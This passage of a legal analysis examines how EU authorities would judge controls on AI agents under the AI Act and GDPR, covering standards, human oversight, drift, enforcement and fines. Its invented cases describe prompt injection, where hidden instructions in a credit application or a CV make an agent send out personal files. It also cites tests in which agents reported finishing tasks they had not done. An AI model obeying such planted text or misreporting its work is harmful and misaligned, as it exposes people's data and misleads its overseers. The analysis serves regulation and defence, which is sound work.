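The biggest practical difference may come from the AI Act's harmonised standards, which have no real equivalent in the GDPR's security rules. The Commission asks the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write a technical standard. Once a reference to it appears in the Official Journal of the EU, a provider that applies the standard has a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities must assume the system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. An authority can rebut this presumption, but it has to show why the system fails those requirements despite following the standard.

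If a harmonised standard under the AI Act required providers to block an agent's access to every tool it does not need, the software company could show that it had done so. It would then be presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers and would have little more to prove. That presumption applies only to the AI Act. Under Article 32 of the GDPR, the controller has to prove that its security was appropriate, and an approved code of conduct or certificate is only one piece of evidence. A data protection authority could treat the same standard as evidence of the state of the art, but it could also ask for more.

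Nannini and colleagues describe seven main drafts, three of which matter most for controls on agents. Most of the drafts were still confidential at the time of their account, in April 2026.

| Draft | Subject | Position in early 2026 | What is public about agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| prEN 18228 | Risk management, Article 9 | Working draft, with over 400 requests for reconsideration | Providers must consider the system's autonomy and how it adapts |
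| prEN 18229-1 | Logging, transparency and human oversight, Articles 12 to 14 | Working draft | The scope includes systems that carry out many steps by themselves |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity, Article 15 | Working draft | It covers access rights, and treats open-ended code execution as a risk |

The cybersecurity draft apparently uses the example of an email agent that only needs to read a mailbox and so should have no right to send or delete messages. Data protection authorities expect the same least privilege. Nannini and colleagues argue that Article 15 also requires a limit the model cannot get around. An instruction not to delete files would not be enough, so the interface should offer the agent no delete function.

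None of the three drafts had reached public enquiry, the stage at which outsiders can comment. Only the draft on quality management had completed that stage, in January. CEN and CENELEC had decided to publish six of the most delayed drafts directly after a positive enquiry vote, to finish by the end of 2026. Gardhouse and colleagues, who updated their article after the Omnibus, still expected the standards in the fourth quarter. Citation in the Official Journal would come after that.

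Late standards have already led the European Union to change the law. The preamble to its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives them as one reason why complying had become a heavier burden than expected. Providers of credit agents now have until December 2027 to comply, but they may have to design their products well before they know exactly what the standards require.

The standards may also leave more to judgement than providers hope. Gardhouse and colleagues give the example of accuracy, for which the planned standard contains metrics and methods but does not specify how accurate a system must be before it can go on the market. The software company would learn how to measure wrong refusals but would still have to decide whether 2% was too many. An authority could easily check whether the company had measured properly, but would find it harder to overrule that decision.

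It is also doubtful whether the drafts deal adequately with agents. Nannini and colleagues report that recent surveys of attacks on agents appeared too late to be used in drafting the cybersecurity standard. They also cite a report by The Future Society, a non-profit organisation, which concluded that the standards would probably not fully address the risks from agents. Even if every standard appears on time, a provider might follow the standards exactly and still be vulnerable to an attack that the drafters had not considered. An authority would then have to rebut the presumption, and it might be reluctant to do so in its first cases.

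If the standards fail, the Commission can issue common specifications, which also give a presumption of conformity. The Omnibus added another route for cybersecurity through the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of products with digital elements. A high-risk system that falls under that law and meets its conditions counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15. Meeting those conditions would not show that the agent was accurate or that anyone could oversee it.

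A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, gives no such presumption. Nannini and colleagues explain that the standard deals with risks to the organisation, whereas the AI Act deals with risks to other people. So the shop should not accept this certificate from a supplier as proof that its credit agent complies.

### Fourteen seconds for each decision

Article 14 is the hardest of these provisions to apply to an agent. It requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, they must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice when it behaves strangely, remain aware of automation bias, interpret its output, override it and stop it.

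On the day of a big sale, the credit agent proposes 2,000 decisions in eight hours, and a single employee has to approve them all. Even without breaks, she has only 14.4 seconds per decision. She can press a button in that time, but she can't read a customer's payment history, find out why the agent refused and decide whether she agrees. If a proper check takes three minutes, the day's decisions require 100 hours of work, and the shop would need thirteen employees.

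An authority could blame both companies for this. The software company designed an approval step that one person cannot use properly at this volume, and the shop assigned only one person to it. Article 26(2) requires the deployer to give its overseers the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and support surely includes time.

Article 14 does not require a person to approve every decision. As Nannini and colleagues read it, the provider's risk assessment determines whether people should check actions before, during or after they happen. The Act has a stricter rule for certain kinds of biometric identification, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. For other systems, a check beforehand is necessary when an action is irreversible and would otherwise leave an unacceptable risk.

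The shop can usually correct a wrongly refused instalment plan the next day, so checking a sample of decisions each day and giving customers a quick way to object might satisfy Article 14 of the AI Act. This might not satisfy Article 22 of the GDPR, which covers automated decisions, and fourteen seconds of an employee's time would probably not count as real human involvement.

Where a decision does need approval, Nannini and colleagues recommend tracing which of the agent's steps depend on it and pausing only those. While the employee considers the instalments, the agent could check whether the sofa is in stock, but it could not confirm the order. This reduces waiting time but doesn't give the employee more time to read.

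### Can people understand and stop an agent?

Requiring fewer approvals helps only if people can judge and stop the agent in the cases that still need approval. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that Article 14(4) rests on the assumptions that a person can follow the system's behaviour in real time and that it is technically possible to stop the system or reverse its actions.

They doubt both assumptions. Agents can act faster than people can follow, and nobody fully understands how they reach their decisions. An automatic stop works only if somebody has foreseen the event that should trigger it, which is difficult in a new situation. A rollback needs a safe earlier state to return to, and there may be none once an agent has made a payment. Oversight also costs money and reduces the independence that made the agent worth buying.

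There is some evidence that agents' behaviour can be hard to read. Nannini and colleagues cite tests by Shapira and colleagues in which agents reported finishing a task when the state of the system showed they had not. An employee who read only the agent's summary would have approved work that had not been done. She needs a log of what happened in the database, recorded independently of the agent's account.

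The problem is more serious for some agents than for others. The credit agent reads a file and produces one of two answers, so an employee can compare the answer with the file. It is also simple to stop, because waiting applications can stay in the queue. An agent that negotiates with forty suppliers at once, sends orders and changes its plan after each reply is much harder to follow, and stopping it halfway could leave the shop with tables but no chairs. Gardhouse and colleagues have shown that Article 14 will be difficult for agents like the second one, but not that it is unworkable for agents in general.

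An authority could also conclude that a high-risk agent nobody can follow or safely stop does not meet Article 14, so the provider must redesign it or keep it off the market. The Act contains no exception for systems whose commercial value depends on running without oversight.

### Agents that change after the assessment

Nannini and colleagues similarly argue that a high-risk agent with untraceable "behavioural drift" cannot currently satisfy the Act's requirements. An agent drifts when its behaviour gradually changes from what the provider assessed, for example because it has stored memories or found new ways to combine its tools.

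The existing assessment already covers some changes, such as when the agent chooses from a documented list of tools and the provider has tested this. If the agent continues to train on customers' data after the sale and nobody planned for this, the change may count as a "substantial modification", which requires a new assessment. Gradual drift is harder to classify because it has no clear date. Product law was designed for separate events, such as software updates, whereas an agent with a growing memory may change slightly every day.

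Suppose the credit agent refused 12% of applicants when the software company assessed it in January, and 19% in June. The customers may have changed, or the agent may have. If the company saved nothing from January, it cannot tell which. If it kept a copy of the January test cases, it can run them again with the June version. A result close to 12% suggests that the customers are different. A result of 18% suggests that the agent has changed, and the company can then compare the saved versions of its memory, tools and rules to find out when it changed.

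Nannini and colleagues recommend this kind of record: regular snapshots of the agent's state, continuous comparison with the original assessment, and a limit that triggers a new assessment. Their conclusion follows almost by definition from the word "untraceable", because a provider that cannot tell whether its agent still behaves as assessed cannot demonstrate that the assessment still holds. This does not rule out every agent that adapts. A provider can avoid much of the problem by fixing the model version and switching off long-term memory, though this makes the product less flexible.

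They also describe the conclusion as the current legal position, but the Omnibus has since delayed the requirements for credit agents until 2 December 2027. Even then, a system already on the market will generally come under them only if its design changes significantly. It is unclear whether drift would count as such a change, since an agent's behaviour may change while its design stays the same. If it does not, an agent sold in November 2027 could drift for years outside these rules, while an identical one sold a month later would have to comply. Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes.

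### Deciding in advance

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, September 2026) proposes a way to oversee agents without watching every action. A person would set the agent's rules, limits and values beforehand, along with the conditions under which it must hand a case to a human. The agent would then work within this framework, and the person would later check the records for problems and revise the rules.

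Their example is an agent that handles dozens of a professor's messages an hour. It might decline one meeting after another for sensible reasons and gradually cut a student off from supervision. An approval button would not help much, because each refusal looks harmless on its own. The professor could prevent the problem by writing down in advance that supervision has priority, or notice it by reviewing the pattern of refusals afterwards.

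For the shop, such rules might let the credit agent approve small amounts by itself but require it to pass any refusal that depends on incomplete data to the employee. If this applied to 5% of the 2,000 applications, she would have 100 cases to review. At three minutes each, they would take five hours, leaving her three hours to check a sample of 60 decisions that the agent had made alone. The sample might show that the rules did not account for some cases, such as customers who had recently moved house.

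Baum and colleagues argue that this approach is compatible with Article 14. Readable records help people understand and monitor the system, as Article 14(4) requires. Rules that express reasons help them interpret its output. Being able to change the rules, together with automatic hand-overs and stops, helps them intervene. The argument is partly persuasive, because Article 14(3) expressly allows measures the provider builds in before sale. But Article 14 also requires effective oversight while the system is in use, so rules written in advance would not be enough without somebody to receive the cases the agent passes on. Baum and colleagues accept this and present their method as an addition to intervention during use.

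They acknowledge its weaknesses. A company could write impressive rules and hold regular reviews without changing what the agent does, which would create an illusion of control. They also think that, on a strict reading of the conditions they set, existing agents do not yet meet them. Where effective oversight of a high-risk agent requires oversight in advance, and nobody can yet make that work, they would postpone using the agent. They are more optimistic than Nannini and colleagues about what Article 14 allows, but in practice they reach a similar position.

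Another limit matters more for the AI Act. Their account of responsibility assumes that one person sets the rules and supervises the agent, and they say it needs more work before it can apply to an institution. Most deployers are institutions. At the shop, the finance manager might write the credit rules, a customer-service employee might handle the difficult cases, and the software company might control the settings. The method could still work, but someone would have to decide who reviews the records and who has authority to change the rules.

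### What the Commission has said about agents

Official guidance could settle some of these disputes. The Commission planned to develop guidelines on the high-risk requirements in 2026, according to EOC's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*. Under the amended Article 96, the Commission's guidelines must cover Articles 8 to 15, 25 and 26, so they should also explain what deployers have to do. Member states must take the guidelines into account when they set and enforce penalties.

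As of early December 2026, the AI Office is not known to have issued guidance specifically about controls on agents. In its answer on agents, the European Commission says the AI Office may develop strategies for the risks if necessary. The Commission has also invited bids for technical help with evaluating the safety and security of agents, which suggests that it does not yet consider the available tests sufficient. Its transparency guidance mentions agents, according to AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the New Rules for Building AI Agents*, but this concerns telling people that they are dealing with AI.

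Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has published more detailed advice on Article 14. Its *Human oversight guideline* goes through the article paragraph by paragraph, including the types of measures and the special rule for biometric identification. The guideline can help a provider organise its documentation, but it does not bind authorities in other countries.

The Commission's guidelines would be especially useful if they explained how far a deployer may go in writing its own rules for an agent. Baum and colleagues leave open whether writing such rules could make the deployer a provider under Article 25, which happens when a company substantially modifies a high-risk system. Choosing among settings that the software company has tested should not have that effect. If writing stricter rules did, the shop would take on the provider's much heavier duties for trying to supervise its agent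 more carefully.

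## Who will judge AI agents, and on what evidence?

National market surveillance authorities will make most of the first decisions on high-risk agents, whatever is in the Commission's guidelines. These authorities check products against EU law and can take them off the market.

### Which authority is responsible?

Which authority is responsible for an AI agent depends on what the agent does, who built it and who uses it. The table applies the rules in the European Commission's *Article 74* and the amended Article 75 to six agents.

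| Agent | Authority under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| A credit agent that a software company builds on another firm's model | The national market surveillance authority |
| A credit agent from the model's own developer | The AI Office for the developer, a national authority for the shop that uses it |
| An agent with which a bank decides on loans | The national financial supervisor |
| An agent that helps the police assess evidence | The data protection authority, or another body that is equally independent |
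| An agent that is a safety component of a medical device | The authority that already supervises medical devices |
| A high-risk agent that an EU institution uses | The European Data Protection Supervisor |

Article 74(8) reserves a role for data protection authorities only in policing, migration, the courts and elections. The rule doesn't cover credit and recruitment, but a country may still choose its data protection authority for them. Luxembourg's draft law does so, according to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tracks these appointments. Italy has chosen its cybersecurity agency, and Germany's draft law names the Federal Network Agency.

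Some products also need approval from a "notified body", an independent organisation that tests and certifies them before sale. According to the Future of Life Institute, this applies to certain biometric systems and to AI in products that already needed such certification. The furniture shop's credit agent does not need this approval, so possibly no outsider will examine it until an authority investigates.

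### Agents from the companies that make the models

Nannini and colleagues explain that an agent built on another firm's model is regulated as two objects, the model and the system around it. The AI Office supervises the model, and a national authority supervises the system. If one company makes both, the Digital Omnibus now gives the AI Office sole responsibility for supervising the system too.

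Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the original Act let the AI Office supervise such systems but did not make it the only authority. The new rule also covers companies in the same group, and AI systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. It applies from 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. For agents from a model's own developer, the rule has exceptions for regulated products, critical infrastructure, the administration of justice, and systems that law enforcement, border authorities or supervised financial institutions provide.

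If the shop replaced its credit agent with one from the model's developer, the AI Office would judge the agent's design and the national authority would judge how the shop used the agent. A national authority that suspects a fault in the design can ask the AI Office to investigate, and the AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will.

The AI Office can enter a company's premises, copy and seal records, and order the company to keep data and explain its system. If a company refuses to cooperate, the Office can impose a penalty of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover for each day of delay. It must publish its decisions, so its cases could become the most useful precedents on agents. However, it may close a case by making a company's promises binding. The public would then learn which controls the company had promised, but not whether the old ones had been adequate.

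### How many countries have named their authorities?

The EU AI Act required member states to appoint a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority, which supervises the certifying bodies, by 2 August 2025. On 17 June 2026, the Future of Life Institute counted nine countries that had appointed both. Another 12 had done part of the work or had draft laws, and six had appointed neither.

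Other counts differ. In March the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) found single points of contact for only eight of the 27 countries on the Commission's list. The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* marks three of the eight as awaiting final adoption. The law firm CMS's *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU* reports that all countries have notified their authorities. The figure of 2,000 is more plausible given that many countries extend the duties of existing inspectorates, and Ireland alone has named 15 bodies. But CMS's claim of full compliance is hard to reconcile with the Future of Life Institute's table, unless CMS counted later appointments or ones that were not yet law.

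The European Parliament and Council of the EU cited delays in setting up national authorities as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. Most countries will probably have an authority by December 2027, but some authorities will have had little time to hire people who can examine an agent.

### From a leak to an order

Suppose the software company starts selling its credit agent in January 2028, when the rules for such systems apply. In March, an applicant hides an instruction in the comments field of a credit application, and the agent sends 3,000 customers' credit files to an outside address.

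The case would probably begin with a report from the software company. Providers must report serious incidents, which include infringements of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. Data protection is a fundamental right, so a leak that breaches the GDPR probably counts. The company must then investigate, assess the risk and correct the fault. It must inform the authority before altering the agent in a way that could hide the cause, so it should save a copy of the agent's settings and memory before repairing anything. The authority has seven days from the report to take appropriate measures.

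If the company keeps quiet, a customer or a competitor can complain, and EU law protects an employee who reports the infringement. The Commission expects complaints from individuals to be an "essential contribution" to enforcement. But Article 85 only requires authorities to take complaints into account and does not entitle the complainant to a decision. The customer of the German savings bank had a stronger position under the GDPR because she could ask a court to review in full how the authority had handled her complaint.

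An authority can also start an investigation on its own initiative. It might search the EU's database for credit agents whose providers have declared them not to be high-risk, and check whether those declarations are true. A provider that misclassified its agent to avoid the rules can be fined for that alone.

Once an authority has sufficient reason to think that an agent presents a risk, it must evaluate whether the agent meets all the Act's requirements. It can draw on several kinds of evidence.

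| Evidence | What it could show about the leak | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation, including the risk file | Whether the company foresaw hidden instructions, and what it decided to do | The authority needs it for its work |
| Training and test data | Whether the company tested the agent against such attacks | The authority needs it for its work |
| Logs | What the agent read, opened and sent | A reasoned request, and the provider controls the logs |
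| The authority's own tests | Whether the attack still works | The authority may test remotely |
| Information about the underlying model | Whether the model had a known weakness | The authority has tried other ways first; the AI Office then has 30 days to supply it |
| Source code | Whether the software checked permissions before sending files | The code is necessary, and other tests and audits have failed or are not enough |

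The EU's general market surveillance rules allow inspectors to obtain a product under a false identity. An inspector could therefore open a trial account, posing as an ordinary business, and send the credit agent a hundred applications containing hidden instructions. The test would reveal more than the company's own report, because the company could not prepare for it.

Source code matters less for an agent than for most software, because much of the agent's behaviour comes from the model. The logs and the list of permissions would usually be better evidence of what caused the leak. But the shop only has to keep the logs under its control for six months, so they may be gone if a customer complains in the eighth.

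If the authority finds that the agent does not comply, it must order the company to correct, withdraw or recall it, and the company has at most 15 working days to do so. That is enough time to limit the agent to opening one applicant's file at a time, but not to solve prompt injection.

If the company does too little, the authority must restrict or ban the agent in its own country and inform the Commission and the other countries. If none of them objects within three months, the measure counts as justified, and the other authorities must take appropriate restrictive measures too. If any of them objects, the Commission decides. One small country's inspectors could therefore get an agent withdrawn across the EU. Fines do not go through this procedure, so they could vary between countries as much as GDPR fines do.

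The authority must also say whether the cause was a shortcoming in a harmonised standard. If the company had followed a standard that overlooked the attack, the case could lead to a revision of the standard.

In the easiest cases, authorities will not have to judge controls. Article 83 lets an authority act when the technical documentation, the declaration of conformity or the registration is missing. New authorities may well start with these cases. They would reach decisions quickly, but other companies would learn little from those decisions about permissions or approvals.

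### How an authority sets the fine

Article 99 sets a maximum fine for each type of infringement. The maximum is the higher of a fixed amount and a share of worldwide annual turnover for a large company, and the lower of the two for a small or medium-sized enterprise. The examples assume a large company with a turnover of €2 billion and a shop with a turnover of €8 million.

| Infringement | Limits | Large company | Shop |
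|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practice | €35 million or 7% | €140 million | €560,000 |
| Most duties of providers and deployers | €15 million or 3% | €60 million | €240,000 |
| Incorrect or misleading information to an authority | €7.5 million or 1% | €20 million | €80,000 |

The Omnibus extended the lower limit to companies of the next size up, except for prohibited practices. The GDPR has no such rule for small businesses. Its maximum fine for inadequate security is €10 million or 2% of turnover, whichever is higher, so the shop could in theory face a far larger fine under the GDPR than under the AI Act. In practice, authorities have fined small organisations much less than the maximum.

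The list of duties with a 3% limit does not include Article 27, which requires the shop to assess the credit agent's effects on fundamental rights. The penalty for skipping that assessment depends on national law.

Within these limits, an authority considers how serious the infringement was, how long it lasted, how many people it affected, and whether the company gained from it. Cooperation and any help the company gave to the people affected count in its favour. Reporting its own infringement may also help.

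One factor is the company's degree of responsibility, "taking into account the technical and organisational measures implemented by it". The GDPR's list of factors uses almost the same words, so arguments from GDPR cases will probably reappear, such as the weight that courts gave to one-record-at-a-time access at 1&1. But this factor only affects the size of the fine. The software company could have good permissions, fast monitoring and trained staff, and still infringe Article 14 because nobody can stop the agent. Its other measures would reduce the fine.

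It is less clear whether an authority must prove intent or negligence before it can fine anyone. The GDPR lists both among the factors for setting a fine, and the CJEU relied partly on that list when it made fault a condition in *Deutsche Wohnen*. The AI Act's Article 99 contains the same factor, so the court could reason the same way. However, Article 101, which covers the Commission's fines on providers of general-purpose models, makes intent or negligence an explicit condition. An authority could argue that the legislature deliberately left that condition out of Article 99. A company's argument that fault is required seems stronger, because the fines are high enough to be punishments and EU courts are reluctant to allow punishment without fault. The dispute might not matter much in a case about prompt injection, because that risk is so widely known that negligence may be easy to prove.

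### When an agent complies and is still a risk

*Article 82* of the EU's AI Act requires an authority to order changes to a high-risk system that complies with the Act but still presents a risk to health or safety, fundamental rights or another public interest. The authority must first evaluate the system and consult the national body responsible for the rights concerned. The software company must then remove the risk from every copy it has sold in the EU, and the authority may set a deadline. The European Commission reviews whether the measure was justified.

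Suppose the software company followed a harmonised standard for cybersecurity exactly, and an independent laboratory confirmed it. In May, researchers publish a new way to hide instructions in scanned payslips, which the credit agent has to read. The agent may still comply, but any applicant can now manipulate it. The authority could require the company to stop the agent from reading payslips until there is a defence against the attack.

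This is not a finding that the company broke the law, so it is no basis for fining the company for its original design. The company could still suffer a considerable loss if the agent is much less useful without payslips. The GDPR has no direct equivalent. A data protection authority would ask whether the shop's security was still appropriate once the new attack was known. If it was, there would be no infringement to correct.

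A provider that shows its controls met the legal standard may therefore still have to change them under Article 82, which makes adequacy less decisive for agents than it has been for databases. The power also creates a risk for providers, because "other aspects of public interest" is a broad phrase and no authority is known to have used the article against an agent. The Commission's review is the main protection against an authority that interprets the phrase too broadly.

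### Two proceedings about one leak

The leak of 3,000 credit files would concern two authorities, because both laws apply to it. The data protection authority would ask the shop, as controller, why the agent could reach the files and send them out. The market surveillance authority would ask the software company why the agent obeyed an applicant, and would ask the shop whether it had followed the instructions for use.

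The two authorities can share some evidence. Under the amended Article 77, bodies that enforce fundamental rights can obtain documents from the market surveillance authority, which must request them from the company if necessary. If the documents are not enough, these bodies can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a technical test of the agent. Each country chooses its own bodies, and Hungary's only entry on the Commission's list is its data protection authority. A risk file that the software company wrote for the AI Act could therefore become evidence in a GDPR case. If the file describes the danger of hidden instructions and recommends a limit that the shop never switched on, it would damage the shop's defence.

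The AI Office has less freedom to share evidence, because it may use information from its investigations of AI systems only for the purposes of the AI Act. So if the agent came from the model's developer, the data protection authority might have to collect some of the same evidence again.

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits double punishment, a rule known as *ne bis in idem*. After a final decision, a person or company cannot face a second criminal trial or punishment for the same offence. The rule can also apply to administrative fines if they are severe and meant to punish. It most clearly prevents an authority from fining the software company again under the same law for the same facts once the first fine is final.

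The EU rule against punishing someone twice for the same offence does not necessarily prevent a GDPR fine and an AI Act fine for the same leak. In *bpost* (2022), the postal regulator and then the competition authority brought proceedings against a Belgian postal company over the same discount system. The CJEU accepted that two sets of proceedings may be lawful if the two laws pursue different aims and companies can foresee the duplication. The authorities must also coordinate, act close together in time, and keep the combined penalty proportionate to the offence. Data security and product safety are different enough aims to make a second fine possible, although no court has yet applied these conditions to the GDPR and the AI Act.

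Several other things remain possible:

- One authority can fine the shop and the other the software company, because they are different companies.
- An authority can order the software company to repair the agent, because a repair order is not a punishment.
- Customers can claim damages.
- Either authority can punish separate conduct, such as a false answer during the investigation.

Under Article 99, an authority setting a fine takes into account any earlier fine under another law for the same act or omission. Suppose the software company has a turnover of €20 million, which puts its AI Act limit at €600,000, and has already paid a €200,000 GDPR fine for the leak. If the market surveillance authority thinks €300,000 is the right total, it might impose €100,000. The Act does not prescribe this subtraction, but the preamble to the Omnibus supports the same result for online platforms, where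 the total must match the seriousness of the infringements. The company should therefore tell each authority about the other's case early.

### Will product inspectors reason like data protection authorities?

A product inspector can check the credit agent's file against a standard in January and find a fault two months before the leak, whereas data protection authorities have mostly started from a breach and worked backwards.

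Data protection authorities sometimes examine controls before any harm is known. CNIL fined a company over readable passwords even though no leak was known. Ireland's Data Protection Commission calls its talks with companies about new AI products a "quasi-regulatory sandbox", separate from formal inquiries, and says these talks increased significantly between 2021 and 2025. Its staff are therefore used to questioning a design before launch, which is close to what the AI Act requires. But in these talks they give advice, whereas a market surveillance authority has to decide whether a product may stay on sale.

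Inspectors are used to having a standard to inspect against. If the harmonised standards are late or vague about agents, they will need something else, and the most detailed guidance that public bodies have published comes from data protection authorities. Inspectors should find it easy to apply what that guidance says about least privilege and logging, because they can test both. The quality of human approval will be harder to judge for inspectors used to measuring products, because a test report can show that the credit agent has a stop button but not whether a tired employee reads what she approves.

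Who judges an agent, and what evidence concerns them most, will depend largely on the country. In Denmark and Malta, the data protection authority is one of the market surveillance authorities, so it may examine an agent under both the AI Act and data protection law. Finland has spread the work over existing inspectorates, including those for energy, transport and medicines. An official who has spent years on electrical safety may treat a missing test report as more serious than an agent's access to 50,000 files, while a former breach investigator might be more concerned about the access.

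Regulators' lack of expertise could cause the kind of dispute that Morele.net had with the Polish authority. Article 84 of the AI Act offers a partial remedy by requiring the Commission to designate testing support structures, which give authorities independent technical advice on request. A test from such a body would be harder to dismiss as the opinion of officials who had never examined an agent.

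So far, the AI Office has mainly asked questions. For example, it made its first formal requests for information in August, and the Commission later put questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. This fits the law, which lets the office hold a "structured dialogue" with a company before it demands documents or measures, and may also reflect how new the office is. A request for information doesn't show which controls the office would accept, so these steps provide little evidence yet of how it would judge a credit agent.

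## How would an authority probably judge a particular agent?

No authority is known to have published a decision on whether an organisation's controls on its own AI agent were adequate. The three cases in this section, including their figures, are therefore invented. Each is assessed in the CJEU's two stages, first the risks and then whether the measures suit those risks, and then under the AI Act.

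Each forecast has a confidence level. Of ten forecasts at 80%, about eight should turn out right. The percentages are judgements and do not come from a statistical model. They apply only if an authority investigates and reaches a decision, which won't happen in most cases where an agent fails.

### A recruitment agent with access to the whole mailbox

In May 2028 the furniture shop is looking for delivery drivers. It rents a recruitment agent from the software company, which launched the product in January and runs it on its own servers. The agent reads applications, ranks candidates and arranges interviews. Recruitment is on the AI Act's high-risk list, so both companies have duties under the Act.

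The shop connects the agent to its entire personnel mailbox, which contains six years of applications, sick notes and pay disputes. One candidate's CV includes an instruction in white text to forward this year's applications to an outside address. The agent sends 310 of them at two in the morning. Nobody has to approve outgoing mail, and no alert goes off. The shop learns of the leak nine days later, when a candidate complains about a caller who knew her entire work history.

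The authority would first consider how likely such an attack was. Anyone can apply for a job, and the agent reads every CV. The AEPD has warned of hidden text in PDFs since February 2026, so the shop could hardly claim in 2028 that the attack was unforeseeable.

The possible harm was also serious. Applications contain home addresses and dates of birth, some mention a disability, and some candidates have not told their current employer they are looking for another job. The mailbox also contains data on people who never applied, such as referees and employees on sick leave. Ireland's Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools* (2026) describes an agent's connection to private messages as access "on an unprecedented scale". The Commission was writing about AI training, but the same access determines how much an attacker can steal.

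At the second stage, the shop could point to strong passwords, a second login factor and a contract with its supplier. It had also instructed the agent never to disclose candidates' data. None of this limited what the agent could do once it had read the hidden line. A separate folder for current applications would have kept the agent from reading the sick notes, and a rule that the agent may write only to the candidate concerned would have stopped the leak. Both cost almost nothing, so the shop cannot argue that they were too expensive.

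An inspector would want four pieces of evidence:

- the permissions of the agent's account on the day of the leak
- the log of sent messages
- any risk assessment from before the launch, with its date
- the software company's instructions for connecting a mailbox

An authority could prove most of the shop's failure from the permissions alone. It would use the software company's instructions to divide the blame between the company and the shop. If the company told customers to connect only a separate folder, the shop ignored that instruction and probably infringed Article 26(1) of the AI Act. If the product worked only with a complete mailbox, the company had designed an agent that exposed far more data than recruitment needs.

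The shop would probably argue that a criminal had deceived its software. That defence fails if the shop's own neglect made the attack possible. In the closest decided case, the Italian authority fined Wind Tre even though callers had posed as technical support. The authority also gave the company 30 days to report how it had closed the gaps, according to Rijo. Those callers deceived people, whereas the candidate deceived a program, but both companies had allowed one successful deception to expose a large amount of data.

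| Likely finding | Confidence | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| The shop infringed Article 32 of the GDPR | 95% | Decided cases on excessive access and missing detection |
| The software company infringed Article 32 as processor | 70% | Decided cases on processors, none of them about agents |
| The software company, as provider, infringed the AI Act | 80% | The wording of Articles 9, 14 and 15, with no decided case |
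| The shop, as deployer, infringed Article 26 of the AI Act | 65% | The wording of Article 26, and instructions that may have been poor |

The lack of an approval step is a less certain ground for a finding against the shop than the excessive access, because only guidance requires approval before an agent sends mail, and no known fine has been based on the lack of it. The authority would not need this ground to find against the shop.

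A harmonised standard on cybersecurity for high-risk AI may exist by 2028. It would probably make a finding against the software company easier, even if standards leave authorities little to judge, which is one objection to forecasts based on GDPR cases. A recruitment agent has to send messages, but the least-privilege rule in the current draft would limit who can receive them. If the final standard contains such a rule, the inspector only has to check whether the product follows it.

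The objection is stronger where the agent fails even though its provider followed a detailed standard, because the authority would then start from a presumption in the provider's favour. But if the standard requires "suitable" tests without defining them, the dispute becomes whether the tests were suitable. Following the standard also doesn't settle whether the shop met its own duty under the GDPR, so the 95% forecast hardly depends on the standards.

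### The same agent with good controls, deceived once

Suppose instead that the shop prepares carefully. It gives the agent a folder containing only current applications. The agent can open one application at a time and write only to that candidate. An employee approves every invitation and rejection. The agent answers practical questions, such as where to park, by itself. It can also see the interview calendar so it can suggest times.

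The shop has written down why it allows this. It expects 1,200 practical questions during the campaign, and approving the answers at two minutes each would take 40 hours. Every month it also sends the agent 200 test CVs with hidden instructions. In the latest round the agent followed the instructions in three of the CVs, but its permissions prevented it from opening anyone else's application.

In June a candidate splits an instruction between a CV and a scanned driving licence, a trick the tests did not include. The agent answers his question about parking and adds the names and interview times of 11 other candidates, copied from the calendar. Software that checks outgoing mail raises an alert within a minute, and an employee stops the agent 12 minutes later, before it sends a second message. The shop reports the breach to the authority and tells the 11 candidates the same day.

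The attack was as likely as in the other version of the case, but the shop had limited the harm it could do. Names and interview times are much less sensitive than complete applications, though the leak could still hurt a candidate whose employer finds out about the interview. The measures match these risks and worked when needed.

The authority cannot infer from the leak alone that the controls were inadequate. In the MediaMarktSaturn case, the German court thought the shop could have done better, for example by handing over goods and contract papers separately, but the CJEU required that court to consider all the evidence about the measures the shop had in place. This requirement is the most important decided point in the shop's favour, because an inspector can always think of a better measure after an incident.

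The inspector would still have two good criticisms. One is that the agent could see who had booked each time, when it only needed to know which times were free. A calendar without names would have been just as useful and would have left no names to leak. The AEPD gives a similar example of an agent that downloads a whole guest list to check one name. The authority might therefore accept the security measures and still find that the shop gave the agent more data than necessary.

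The other criticism comes from the Rule of 2, because the agent reads unchecked input, can see personal data and sends some replies without supervision. Read strictly, the Spanish guidance does not allow that combination, however narrow the access. The shop would answer that it approved the important messages and had calculated the cost of approving the rest. A Spanish inspector might be harder to convince than one in a country without such guidance.

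| Likely finding | Confidence | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| The shop did not infringe Article 32 of the GDPR | 65% | Decided: a breach is not enough. Analogy: these particular controls suffice |
| The authority does not fine the shop | 90% | The *Land Hessen* judgment, and the need to establish fault |
| The software company, as provider, did not infringe the AI Act | 70% | The wording of Articles 9, 14 and 15, with no decided case |
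| The shop, as deployer, did not infringe Article 26 of the AI Act | 85% | The wording of Article 26, assuming the shop followed the instructions |

A fine is much less likely than a finding of infringement, because the shop, like the German savings bank in *Land Hessen*, had sound measures and reacted promptly. The shop also told those affected about the breach. According to SCL's *CJEU rules that a supervisory authority is not required to exercise* (2024), the bank did not tell its customer, because its data protection officer saw no particular risk for her.

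The software company may have to act even if it complied. It would need to check whether the same trick works at its other customers, and the market surveillance authority could order it to correct the agent if the agent still presents a risk.

The shop's defence depends on its records, and the inspector would want to know when the shop wrote them. A test report from April is good evidence, but one written the week after the attack is not. The AEPD recommends protecting the record against later changes, which would settle most doubts about dates. The inspector should also ask for the failed tests. If the file shows that the agent obeyed three of 200 test instructions, it is more credible than one with a perfect score, because it shows that the shop tested seriously and knew it had to rely on permissions.

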